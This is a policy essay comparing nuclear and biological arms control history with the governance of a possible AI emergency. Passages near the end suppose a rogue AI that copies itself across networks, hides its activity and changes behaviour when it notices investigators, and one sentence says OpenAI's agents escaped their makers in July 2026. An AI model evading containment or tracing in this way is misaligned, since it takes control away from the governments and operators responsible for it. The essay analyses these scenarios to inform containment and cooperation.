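Many historians doubt that either government wanted a deal. Baruch supported international control only on terms that required the United States to give up very little, and he thought that if negotiations failed, the country would stay ahead for decades. Williams quotes him as saying that America could get what it wanted because "we've got it and they haven't". Zaidi and Dafoe also cite the historian Shane Maddock's harsher reading that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda. Truman's commitment is unclear. He was interested enough to have a plan drawn up, but by mid-1946 his administration was negotiating mainly so that the Soviet Union would be blamed for the failure.

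Stalin had committed himself after Hiroshima to building a bomb. Historians think he used the Gromyko plan for propaganda, and perhaps to learn more about the American programme. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report, on the other hand, seems to have been meant as a workable plan. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) says that the Soviets were cautiously interested in it before Baruch made his changes, and Oppenheimer dismissed Baruch's version as "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". Baruch may therefore have ruined a real opportunity, but the original plan would probably have failed too, because it also had the Americans give up their bombs last, and Stalin was hostile to any foreign inspectors on Soviet territory.

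If neither leader wanted an agreement, the talks were a poor test of whether a better sequence of concessions could have worked between governments that wanted one, and they are weaker evidence against international control than they first appear. But their insincerity was partly a result of the sequencing problem. A leader who expects the other side to take his concessions and leave has good reason to treat negotiations as public relations.

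### Arsenals and mutual assured destruction

After the talks failed, both countries built as many weapons as they could. The United States had 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 a year later. The number of warheads had passed 10,000 by 1959. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, in 1952, and the Soviet Union soon had its own. Britain, France and China tested atomic bombs between 1952 and 1964. Some American generals and commentators had wanted to attack the Soviet programme before it succeeded, but the government did not.

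A large arsenal does not necessarily make a country safe. If its bombers sit on a few known airfields, an enemy might destroy them all in a surprise attack. In a crisis, both sides would then be tempted to fire first, because whoever waited could lose everything. Strategists proposed a second-strike force, made up of weapons that would survive an attack and could still destroy the attacker. From 1960 the United States sent submarines to sea with nuclear missiles. It also put missiles in underground silos and kept some bombers ready to take off at short notice. Later in the decade, the Soviet Union built a force that could survive an attack.

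Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, made this into a planning rule called assured destruction. By 1968 he wanted enough surviving weapons to kill between a fifth and a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. He thought more weapons than that would add little. Once the Soviet Union could do the same to the United States, assured destruction became mutual. The strategist Donald Brennan popularised the abbreviation MAD, for mutual assured destruction, to mock the policy.

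Mutual assured destruction grew out of an arms race that both sides had wanted to win. Nobody designed it in advance to keep the peace, though many analysts think it did. ScienceBlog's *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* reports on a RAND paper that credits it with keeping "an uneasy peace" between the superpowers. The two countries did avoid a direct war, but nobody can say how much of that was due to deterrence and how much to luck.

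Zaidi and Dafoe point out that a country with a secure second-strike force gains little from extra warheads, so it can accept a limit, but they see no obvious point at which a more capable AI system would stop being an advantage. If they are right, rivals in AI might never reach a level at which both would find a freeze acceptable.

### The Cuban crisis and the hotline

The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war in October 1962, after American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed on the thirteenth day of the crisis. In return, Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey.

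The two leaders had trouble communicating. Their letters took hours to send, translate and deliver, and Khrushchev announced one offer on the radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow, which became known as the hotline. It carried typed messages instead of phone calls, to give leaders time to think and reduce the risk of mistranslation. The agreement was modest and easy to reach, because neither side had to give up weapons or admit inspectors.

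The Cuban missile crisis is also the closest case in this history to losing control of a weapon. On its most dangerous day, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission, and another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake. Neither leader wanted either event. But the officers still answered to governments that wanted to avoid war, and Khrushchev could order his not to shoot down another plane. A hotline is useful because the leader at the other end can stop at least most of what the caller fears.

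### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

By the early 1960s American officials expected the bomb to spread widely. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes McNamara's forecast that eight more countries might have it by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He thought the cost might then fall by a factor of two to five, allowing many more countries to build it. Four of the eight eventually built bombs.

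Neither superpower wanted more countries to acquire nuclear weapons. They began serious negotiations in Geneva in 1965, opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in 1968 and brought it into force in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the IAEA. In exchange, they could have peaceful nuclear technology, and the countries that already had the bomb promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

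The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided the dispute that had blocked agreement in 1946, because nobody had to disarm first. It let the United States and the Soviet Union keep every warhead they had, with no deadline for giving any up, and required countries without the bomb to accept inspectors.

The inspections were also less ambitious than Oppenheimer's plan. The IAEA did not own any mines. By the 1950s, Summerscales writes, prospectors had found far more uranium than anyone expected, so controlling the supply was no longer realistic. Inspectors checked records and measured nuclear material instead. In the mid-1960s the Los Alamos physicist Bob Keepin started a programme to develop instruments for this work, including ones that can estimate how much uranium or plutonium is in a container without damaging the contents. Such measurement works because the material is physical and gives off radiation,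 and inspectors can add up the amounts.

Limits on the superpowers themselves also depended on what outsiders could see or measure. The Soviet Union had refused for years to let Western inspectors in, but satellites, earthquake sensors and air sampling let each side watch the other from a distance. Most nuclear tests were banned in 1963, and missile launchers were limited in 1972. Observing a launcher from space did not require the host's permission, and it revealed less than a visit would have.

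The treaty was weak in its early years, when Asterisk compares it to a white picket fence. France and China refused to join, as did several countries with weapons programmes, including India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. Offering peaceful technology could also backfire. Summerscales names France, India and Pakistan as countries that received peaceful nuclear help in the 1950s or later and went on to build weapons.

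These arrangements still depend on relations between the main powers. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that superpower cooperation historically held the system together, and that rivalry is now eroding it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 with no replacement. Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's growing arsenal had both made it harder to extend. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's members also failed to agree on a final document at their 2026 review conference, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

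### How well the lessons hold up

One of Zaidi and Dafoe's main lessons is that extreme proposals can win wide support in a crisis but may not keep it. The American government adopted a plan to give up its most powerful weapon, and ten members of the UN commission voted for the plan. But many supporters had other motives. Byrnes set up the Acheson–Lilienthal committee partly to keep atomic policy in his own department. Others wanted to please voters or embarrass the Soviet Union. Public support fell when newspapers reported in February 1946 that Soviet spies had been after atomic secrets. By mid-1947 even Oppenheimer was asking the American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

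The public was also inconsistent. In September 1945, about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb with other countries, but 90% thought the United States could not keep the secret for long.

Governments may have proposed world control of atomic weapons without intending to accept it, so an official proposal is weak evidence of what a government would do. In an AI emergency, a government might call for a worldwide shutdown because it wanted one, or because it expected a rival to refuse and take the blame.

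Another lesson is that secrecy harms decision-making. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, decided who could know what. From late 1945 he usually said that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb, but it took four. His estimate relied on a secret American effort to buy up the world's good uranium, so hardly anyone could check his reasoning. Bush, Conant and Leo Szilard had reasons to expect a much faster Soviet programme, but secrecy rules kept them from making their case properly.

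American forces did not know how many bombs they had. In January 1946 one group of military planners chose 17 Soviet cities as targets and assumed that 196 bombs would be available, including reserves. At the end of that year the country had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947 how small the stockpile was.

This evidence is strong because it doesn't depend on how the talks turned out. We can see that people made bad estimates and why they made them. More openness would not necessarily have produced a treaty. Zaidi and Dafoe think better-informed policymaking probably would not have been enough. Secrecy can also help people compromise. Kennedy could more easily promise to remove the missiles from Turkey because the public did not know about the promise.

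In *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (2025), Benjamin Boudreaux and his colleagues at RAND compare the failed Baruch Plan of 1946 with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. They argue that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it would have preserved American dominance, and that rivals will not think such a proposal fair. They think the superpowers' mutual vulnerability and shared interest had made a treaty possible by 1968.

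The explanation fits the superpowers well, but fairness can't explain everything. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also preserved an advantage for the few countries that already had the bomb, and most of the others eventually joined anyway. The difference was that the Soviet Union now shared the advantage. A proposal to restrict AI might therefore succeed without being fair, as long as the countries able to block it benefited from it. The countries left out would still need a reason to accept it, such as access to useful technology or protection by an ally.

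We also can't separate the effect of vulnerability from the other changes between 1946 and 1968. Stalin had died, satellites could photograph missile sites, China had tested a bomb, and the Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened both superpowers. Any of these might have made agreement easier. Zaidi and Dafoe list several changes that might have rescued international control in the 1940s, including equal military strength and an earlier death for Stalin, and they think only changes on that scale would have been enough. Because the episode is in some ways a single case, they advise paying more attention to how people reasoned and behaved than to the final result. That seems sensible, since the repeated misjudgements about Soviet progress are better evidence than the failure of one treaty and the success of another.

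### What the case implies for an AI emergency

Every measure in this history was aimed at the people who controlled the weapons. Bohr wanted to negotiate with them, Baruch to punish them and McNamara to deter them. Much of this experience would be relevant if a state launched an AI attack. But a bomb in storage does not copy itself or choose a target, so an AI system that acted on its own would have no counterpart in the nuclear case, and governments could not settle the matter by reaching an understanding with each other.

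Governments might find it easier to cooperate against a rogue AI, since they would have a common opponent. But they could again disagree about who should go first. If stopping the system meant shutting down large data centres in both the United States and China, whichever government acted first would lose computing power that its economy and armed forces relied on, without knowing whether the other would follow. Letting foreign experts check that the machines were off might also show a rival where to strike or what to steal. Each side had the same fears in 1946, but this time the two governments might have only hours to overcome them.

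The history also gives some reason to doubt that a disaster would quickly bring governments together. Few warnings could be clearer than Hiroshima, and it came at the end of a war, when people were unusually willing to try new international institutions. Even so, more than twenty years passed before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Hiroshima is an imperfect comparison, because the United States had used the bomb deliberately and could reasonably see it as an advantage. A rogue AI that damaged every country's power grid would look less like an advantage to anyone. But governments that wanted to keep their own AI systems running could still disagree about how much to switch off.

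The hotline is probably the most useful precedent for the first hours, because the two governments set it up in advance and it cost them almost nothing. A similar line could help a government tell a rival that it had not ordered an attack, and ask the rival to shut down particular machines. The rival would have to believe the message, though. It would also have to be able to reach the companies that owned the machines, whereas in 1963 each leader already commanded the weapons that the other was worried about.

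## Case history: biological weapons and genetic engineering

Unlike a nuclear weapon, a germ may spread beyond where its owner puts it. An army that releases smallpox can infect its own soldiers, their families and countries outside the war. Anthrax hardly ever passes from one person to another, but the wind can carry its spores beyond the target. Of all the weapons that governments have tried to control, biological weapons are the most similar to an AI system that copies itself from machine to machine. Governments agreed to ban them completely in 1972, but the Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

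### The Geneva Protocol and Nixon's renunciation

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war and, at Poland's suggestion, the use of bacteriological weapons. Countries could still develop and stockpile these weapons, and many reserved the right to use them if an enemy did so first. Japan signed the protocol but did not ratify it, and its army spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War. By some accounts, more than a thousand Japanese soldiers died after entering areas their own side had contaminated.

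The US Senate did not approve the protocol until 1974, after the United States had built and destroyed a biological arsenal. According to *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009), the arsenal included two types of agent for killing people, three for making them too ill to fight and two for destroying crops.

The US government had given little thought to what these weapons were for. An official review, *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), stated that the country had never had a fully developed policy on them. Defence secretary Melvin Laird had pressed for a review soon after President Nixon took office. Nerve gas from an army test in Utah had killed thousands of sheep in 1968, and critics were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

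On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its work to defence. In February 1970 he extended the policy to toxins, the poisons that living things produce, and the army destroyed its stockpile over the next three years.

In public, Nixon said that germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". His advisers also doubted its military value, since the weather could ruin an attack and victims would take days to fall ill. But the weapons probably worked. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* says the programme had just come to fruition after 25 years, and trials over the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that an aerosol could cover a very large area. The better argument was that the United States didn't need them, because it had nuclear weapons. Nixon told his speechwriter William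 Safire that "we'll nuke 'em" if anyone used germs against the country.

Biological weapons were also cheap. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, argued that the United States would be foolish to perfect a weapon that much poorer countries could copy. The United States already had nuclear weapons, which few other countries could afford.

Nixon's decision to keep chemical weapons is the best evidence that military value mattered most. His formal order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), required officials to treat chemical and biological warfare as separate subjects. The United States promised not to use chemical weapons first, but it kept a stockpile so that it could retaliate in kind. People found chemical weapons repugnant too, but the armed forces thought they might need them. Governments did not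 sign a treaty banning them until 1993.

### A treaty without inspectors

Nixon's decision made a treaty easier because the United States had already given up what it would otherwise have had to bargain over. Britain had proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in 1968. The Soviet Union had wanted to deal with chemical weapons at the same time, but it dropped that demand in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) calls it the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction.

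Members may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. They also may not make equipment for using such agents or toxins as weapons. A laboratory can therefore keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but it would struggle to justify keeping a tonne. Specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that the rule covers even germs not yet discovered. The drawback is that anyone checking a laboratory has to work out what its owner intends.

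The convention has no inspectors. A member who suspects a violation can consult the others or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Britain had wanted the UN to investigate alleged attacks, but the Soviet Union opposed foreign inspections. Inspections would also have been difficult. The same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a government can destroy its stock before a visit and regrow it from a small sample. American officials accepted a treaty without inspections partly because they thought the weapons had little use and the United States would still have its nuclear deterrent if the Soviet Union cheated.

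Technical difficulty can't be the whole explanation. The chemical industry is also full of dual-use equipment, but Wasil and colleagues point out that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must accept a challenge inspection with as little as 12 hours' notice. Governments negotiated that treaty at the end of the Cold War, when the Soviet Union had become much more willing to let inspectors in.

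### Sverdlovsk and the Soviet programme

The Soviet Union joined the convention and expanded its programme. From 1973 Biopreparat, which outwardly made civilian medicines, secretly developed weapons. Wasil and colleagues put its workforce at more than 50,000 and say that it stockpiled anthrax and smallpox, with some agents ready for use on intercontinental missiles. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later said he had believed that the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, the United States had no good way to prove that it had ended its own programme.

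On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city of more than a million people near the Ural Mountains. At least 66 people died. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked for an explanation in 1980 and did not believe the answer, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave it no right to inspect the site.

The truth took more than a decade to come out. The KGB confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, kept tissue samples and notes from the autopsies. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the meat story in the United States, and some scientists, including Meselson, found it plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible, and the pathologists' samples showed that the victims had breathed in the spores. Meselson then took a team to the city to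 find out where the victims had been on 2 April. In a 1994 paper in *Science* they reported that most had been in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory, in line with the wind that day. Farm animals had died further along the same line. This pattern is better evidence than Yeltsin's admission, since he had political reasons to discredit the Soviet government.

Defectors revealed the wider programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, went to Britain in 1989, and Alibek went to the United States in 1992. Wasil and colleagues blame the lack of verification for the failure to detect the programme sooner. This is partly right, but inspections might not have been enough. British and American experts, guided by Pasechnik's information, visited four Biopreparat sites in 1991. They saw much that made them suspicious, but their hosts denied everything.

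Inspectors did better in Iraq, which had lost a war and had to let them in. By 1995 they had traced imports of far more bacterial growth medium than Iraqi hospitals could have used, and Iraq admitted making biological weapons. Even with broad access and a material they could trace, the inspectors took about four years to expose the program.

### The search for verification

Members of the convention have been trying to strengthen it since the 1980s. They are supposed to report each year on matters such as their biodefence programmes and unusual outbreaks, but *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* (Giordano, 2025) notes that the reports vary in quality and not every country takes part. In 1991 members asked a group of experts to study possible verification measures, and in 1995 the Ad Hoc Group began negotiating a legally binding protocol. In 1997 it was still discussing how to structure the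 agreement and had another 38 working papers to consider (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1997). Its eventual draft would have required countries to declare certain sites and accept visits to them, and would have allowed investigations of suspected violations.

The United States rejected the draft in 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that a country could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". American officials also worried that visitors would learn companies' trade secrets. More intrusive inspections would have addressed Mahley's objection but put trade secrets at greater risk. Both concerns were reasonable, because the details that distinguish a vaccine plant from a weapons plant may be the ones a company most wants to keep private.

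Members did not formally return to verification until 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. They asked it to consider measures, including possible legally binding ones, according to the group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). They had hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025, but it did not.

The American position seemed to change in September 2025, when President Trump promised the UN "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" after more than two decades of American opposition to verification (The Trench, *A very thin gruel, indeed*). *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) urged members to use the political opening and worry less about the details. But proposals to detect weapons programmes with AI are largely untested, according to *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*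 (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026). At the working group's 2026 meetings, the United States questioned the wording on legally binding measures. It also wanted verification to focus on the articles that ban the weapons and require members to destroy them, while many other delegations wanted it to cover more of the treaty.

By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed at least informally on 93.5% of the text of their report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure overstates how close they were to success, because the group works by consensus and Iran and Russia had both objected. The unsettled passages also included some of the oldest disputes, such as when a country may refuse to export biological materials. On the first day of the August session, several delegations declined to confirm wording they had already accepted in informal talks.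 Leonardo Bencini, who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, appealed for agreement that week as the group's final session opened on 7 December 2026. Even an agreement would not produce any inspections, because on verification delegates had agreed only that a review conference in 2027 should set up another working group to discuss it.

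Even so, CBW Events credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread, as many people had feared they would. That is plausible, but the treaty's influence is hard to separate from the reasons Nixon gave up the weapons. If most governments saw little use for them, few would have built them even without a treaty.

### The recombinant DNA pause and Asilomar

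Biologists dealt with a related danger themselves in the 1970s. They had learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people, and Berg put off the experiment.

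In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that inserted DNA from animal viruses. Scientists appear to have complied. The pause lasted about seven months, until around 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975.

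The scientists decided that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. Scientists would continue to hold off on the most dangerous experiments, such as those using DNA from highly infectious germs. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued guidelines based on these ideas. It relaxed them within a few years as the work came to look safer.

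The pause succeeded under favourable conditions. Few laboratories could do the experiments, many of the researchers knew one another, and most depended on public funders who could withdraw their grants. The researchers gave up a small part of their work for a short time, and few had commercial interests at stake. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that a similar agreement would be harder to reach now that many biologists worked for private companies. Most AI developers also work for private companies, which may help explain why they ignored the pause letter that Vermeer contrasts with Asilomar.

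The Asilomar organisers also left biological warfare off the agenda, and Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly trying to use genetic engineering to make more dangerous germs. The scientists could make rules for research that they knew about and that their funders controlled, but they had no influence over a secret state programme.

### How far AI resembles biology

AI is more like biology than like nuclear technology in several ways. Someone who steals a vial of bacteria can grow more, and someone who steals a model's weights can make more copies. Both have many peaceful uses. Both can also escape from the people who made them, as anthrax did in Sverdlovsk and OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

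Inspectors would face similar problems. Giordano points out that a biological weapon may no longer be a single object, because people can send genetic sequences and laboratory instructions as data. Zakaria and Naik (2025), in *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, warn that a weapon could come from a network of small laboratories with AI design tools and machines for making DNA. The paper proposes replacing a verdict of guilty or innocent with a scale of compliance. That could help build trust over several years, but a government deciding whether to cut off a foreign data centre would need a definite answer within hours.

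AI differs most from biological weapons in its value to governments. Nixon gave up biological weapons, which he thought he could do without, but kept the chemical weapons that his armed forces wanted. AI is useful to armies, intelligence agencies and a large part of the economy, and a government that gave it up would expect its rivals to overtake it. The history of biological weapons therefore gives little reason to expect states to renounce advanced AI, even if they agree that it is dangerous.

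Governments might be more willing to renounce a narrower class of weapons, such as AI weapons that spread on their own. A powerful state has other ways to attack a rival's networks, and a weapon that copied itself could spread to that state's own hospitals and power stations. Nixon gave up biological weapons for similar reasons. However, the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons and still built a huge biological weapons programme. A ban would also not cover an AI system that spread by accident, because no government would have intended to use it as a weapon.

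### What outbreak control suggests about a self-spreading AI

If an AI system began copying itself across computer networks, officials might well respond as they would to an epidemic, by finding infected machines, cutting them off, tracing what they had been in contact with and protecting the rest. The Soviet Union contained a smallpox outbreak this way in 1971 in Aralsk, a port in Kazakhstan. A Soviet weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea probably caused the outbreak, though some specialists doubt this. Ten people caught smallpox and three died. The authorities sealed off the city, isolated people who might have been infected and vaccinated nearly 50,000 residents within weeks. The outside world did not learn about the outbreak until 2002.

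Smallpox is unusually easy to contain. It causes an obvious rash, people seldom pass it on before they feel ill, and a vaccine works even a few days after exposure. Influenza is much harder to contain. In 1977 a strain that had disappeared twenty years earlier came back and spread around the world. It was almost identical to samples from about 1950, so many researchers think it came from a laboratory freezer, perhaps through a vaccine trial. An AI system that hid its activity would be more like influenza than smallpox, and a stored copy could start a new outbreak long after the first was over.

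The Conficker worm, a self-copying program that appeared in 2008, shows how well outbreak control works on ordinary software. Microsoft had already issued an update that closed the security hole it used, but the worm infected millions of computers whose owners had not installed it. Security companies and internet authorities then together blocked the web addresses from which the worm could receive instructions. This largely prevented its creators from using it, but many machines were still infected years later. An AI system could be harder to contain, because it might look for a new way in after someone closed the first one. It might also notice that investigators were tracing it and change its behaviour in response, which no biological virus can do.

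In other respects an AI outbreak would be easier to fight. People can wipe a computer and restore it from a backup. If Thickstun is right that few sites can host a leading model, responders could isolate those sites early. This would disrupt far less than a general quarantine of networks, which would also cut off the responders.

The Soviet cases also suggest that a government might work hard to contain an AI outbreak at home while lying about it to other countries. In Sverdlovsk the authorities vaccinated tens of thousands of people and kept blaming contaminated meat for years. A government whose military AI had escaped would have similar reasons to hide it, and so might a company. Other countries would then lose the time in which isolating a few sites could still work. In public health, the International Health Regulations partly address this problem. They require countries to report certain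 outbreaks to the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing them, and they let the organization act on reports from other sources and ask the government concerned to confirm them. An equivalent for AI would need engineers and network operators who could raise an alarm abroad without waiting for their government to admit the outbreak.

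## The record of attacks on other states' weapons programmes

A treaty works only if the other side agrees to it. Some governments have instead attacked weapons programmes they feared, by bombing plants, sabotaging machines or killing scientists. A government that thought a foreign data centre was running a dangerous AI system would have similar options. The nuclear record is the best evidence of how often states choose such attacks and what the attacks achieve.

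### How often states attack

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected every known case since 1941 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities, or seriously considered it but held back. Their 2010 paper, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, analyses the cases up to 2000 in which the target did not yet have nuclear weapons. They define an attack as the use of force against facilities related to a weapons programme in order to delay a bomb.

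The rejected plans are an important part of the dataset because a list of attacks alone cannot show what makes states attack. They are also the hardest part to get right. Armed forces draw up plans that no leader means to use, and the list is probably incomplete because governments keep their discussions of possible attacks secret.

Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on countries without nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars already under way. The Allies repeatedly attacked a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi plants in 1991. Israel carried out the only two peacetime strikes up to 2012, on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Fuhrmann also describes plans that leaders dropped. Egypt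 planned to attack Israel's main nuclear site in 1967, and the Soviet Union asked for American help against South Africa in the 1970s. In the 1980s, Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant but called it off at the last minute.

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a state is more likely to attack, or consider attacking, another state's weapons programme when the two have a history of violent conflict, the target's government is highly autocratic, or their foreign policy interests diverge. Neither the prospect of retaliation nor international condemnation seemed to deter states. Fox and colleagues re-ran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same figure for violent conflict, which confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test how Fuhrmann and Kreps coded the cases.

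The finding about retaliation is hard to reconcile with Fuhrmann's own case histories. He says the United States decided against bombing China and North Korea partly because of the likely military consequences, and India decided against bombing Pakistan partly because it feared condemnation. There are so few attacks that a statistical test could easily miss an effect. Such consequences may also matter mostly when a leader who is already considering a strike makes the final decision.

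Secret operations are more common than air strikes. Horschig's *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* counts 70 known operations between 1940 and 2023, including cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations. Fifteen took place in the early 2020s, more than in all of the 1980s, although better reporting could explain some of the increase. Without the operations attributed to Israel, the total would be much smaller. Most states that worried about a rival's programme did not attack it.

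### Strikes that governments considered and dropped

Some American officers and officials wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build a large arsenal. President Truman publicly rejected preventive war in 1950, and the air force suspended a general who had advocated it. NSC 68, a secret policy paper from that year, opposed preventive war on practical as well as moral grounds. It argued that an atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender, and that the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe. Before 1949, the United States also had few bombs and poor information about where the Soviet plants were.

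China looked like an easier target. President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb, and his officials discussed using tactical nuclear weapons or sending Taiwanese saboteurs to the mainland. In 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow find out whether Khrushchev would help or at least stand aside, but Khrushchev was not interested. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. A State Department study had argued that an attack would only buy time and might miss plants that American intelligence had not found.

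That warning was sound. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, and the debris contained enriched uranium instead of the plutonium that American analysts had expected. A strike on the suspected plutonium plant might not have prevented the test.

In *All Options on the Table*, Whitlark argues that leaders' individual beliefs explain decisions about whether to attack a weapons programme better than the balance of power does. According to an H-Diplo/ISSF review of her earlier work, greater optimism seems to have ended consideration of military options just before the Chinese test. Comparing Kennedy with Johnson is an imperfect test of her argument because, although they faced much the same Chinese programme, Johnson also knew by 1964 that the Soviet Union would not help.

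Five years later the Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear sites during fighting on their border. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react, and the answer was discouraging. By then China had a few bombs, and the two countries began talks instead.

In 1994 the Clinton administration considered striking North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. William Perry, the defence secretary, later said the government had been "prepared to risk a war" to stop the programme. But Seoul was within range of North Korean artillery, and a diplomatic deal ended the crisis. The deal later collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

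### What five attacks achieved

| Attack | Main target | Delay | Retaliation | What the target did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel on Iraq, 1981 | One reactor, not yet operating | Disputed | None at the time | Began a larger, secret effort to enrich uranium |
| Israel on Syria, 2007 | One reactor, not yet operating | Apparently permanent | None | Bulldozed the site |
| Stuxnet on Iran, about 2009–10 | Centrifuges at Natanz | Estimates run from almost nothing to two years | Probably cyberattacks on American banks and a Saudi oil company | Installed more centrifuges |
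| Israel and the United States on Iran, June 2025 | Enrichment plants and related sites | Months, by American estimates | Missiles at Israel and an American base in Qatar | Kept inspectors out of the bombed sites |
| Israel and the United States on Iran, from February 2026 | Mostly conventional forces | Little more than in 2025, by an American estimate in May | A wider war and disrupted shipping | Still has not accounted for its enriched uranium |

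### Iraq and Syria

In June 1981 Israel destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi research reactor that France had supplied under international safeguards. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Its supporters think it kept Saddam Hussein from getting the bomb. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the pilots for making his job easier. Amos Yadlin, who flew in the raid and later ran Israeli military intelligence, wrote that neither the Iraqi nor the Syrian programme was ever "fully resumed" after Israel's attacks.

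The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* calls this misleading at best. It cites research showing that the raid convinced Iraq's leaders that they needed their own deterrent. An article in *International Security* found that Iraq's effort became "far more focused and determined" after the raid, and that by 1991 the country was close to being able to build a weapon. Critics of the raid add that Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs, and that French technicians and international inspectors would probably have noticed an attempt.

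The supporters have a reasonable argument about the reactor itself. France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme after the raid, and Iraq never got another reactor like it. But Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret, and the programme's workforce grew into the thousands. In 1991 American bombers missed some of the plants, partly because the United States did not know they existed. UN inspectors found and dismantled much of the programme after the war.

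Saddam might have started the secret programme anyway, since he was fighting Iran and wanted to dominate the region. But the effort became much larger soon after the raid, which supports the critics. The war over Kuwait, which Saddam began, finally stopped it. The raid probably closed one route to the bomb but made Iraq try harder on another that outsiders could not see.

Israel's attack on Syria's programme was a clearer success. North Korea was helping Syria build a reactor at al-Kibar, and in 2007 the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush later wrote that the air force could have destroyed it, "no sweat", but that bombing a country without warning would cause "severe blowback". Israel bombed the reactor in September. Israel did not officially acknowledge the attack for more than ten years, which let Syria avoid admitting what it had lost,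 and Syria did not retaliate. Few other governments objected. Syria had depended on foreign help and one main facility, so the bombing left it with little to rebuild from, and civil war broke out in 2011 before it had much chance to start again.

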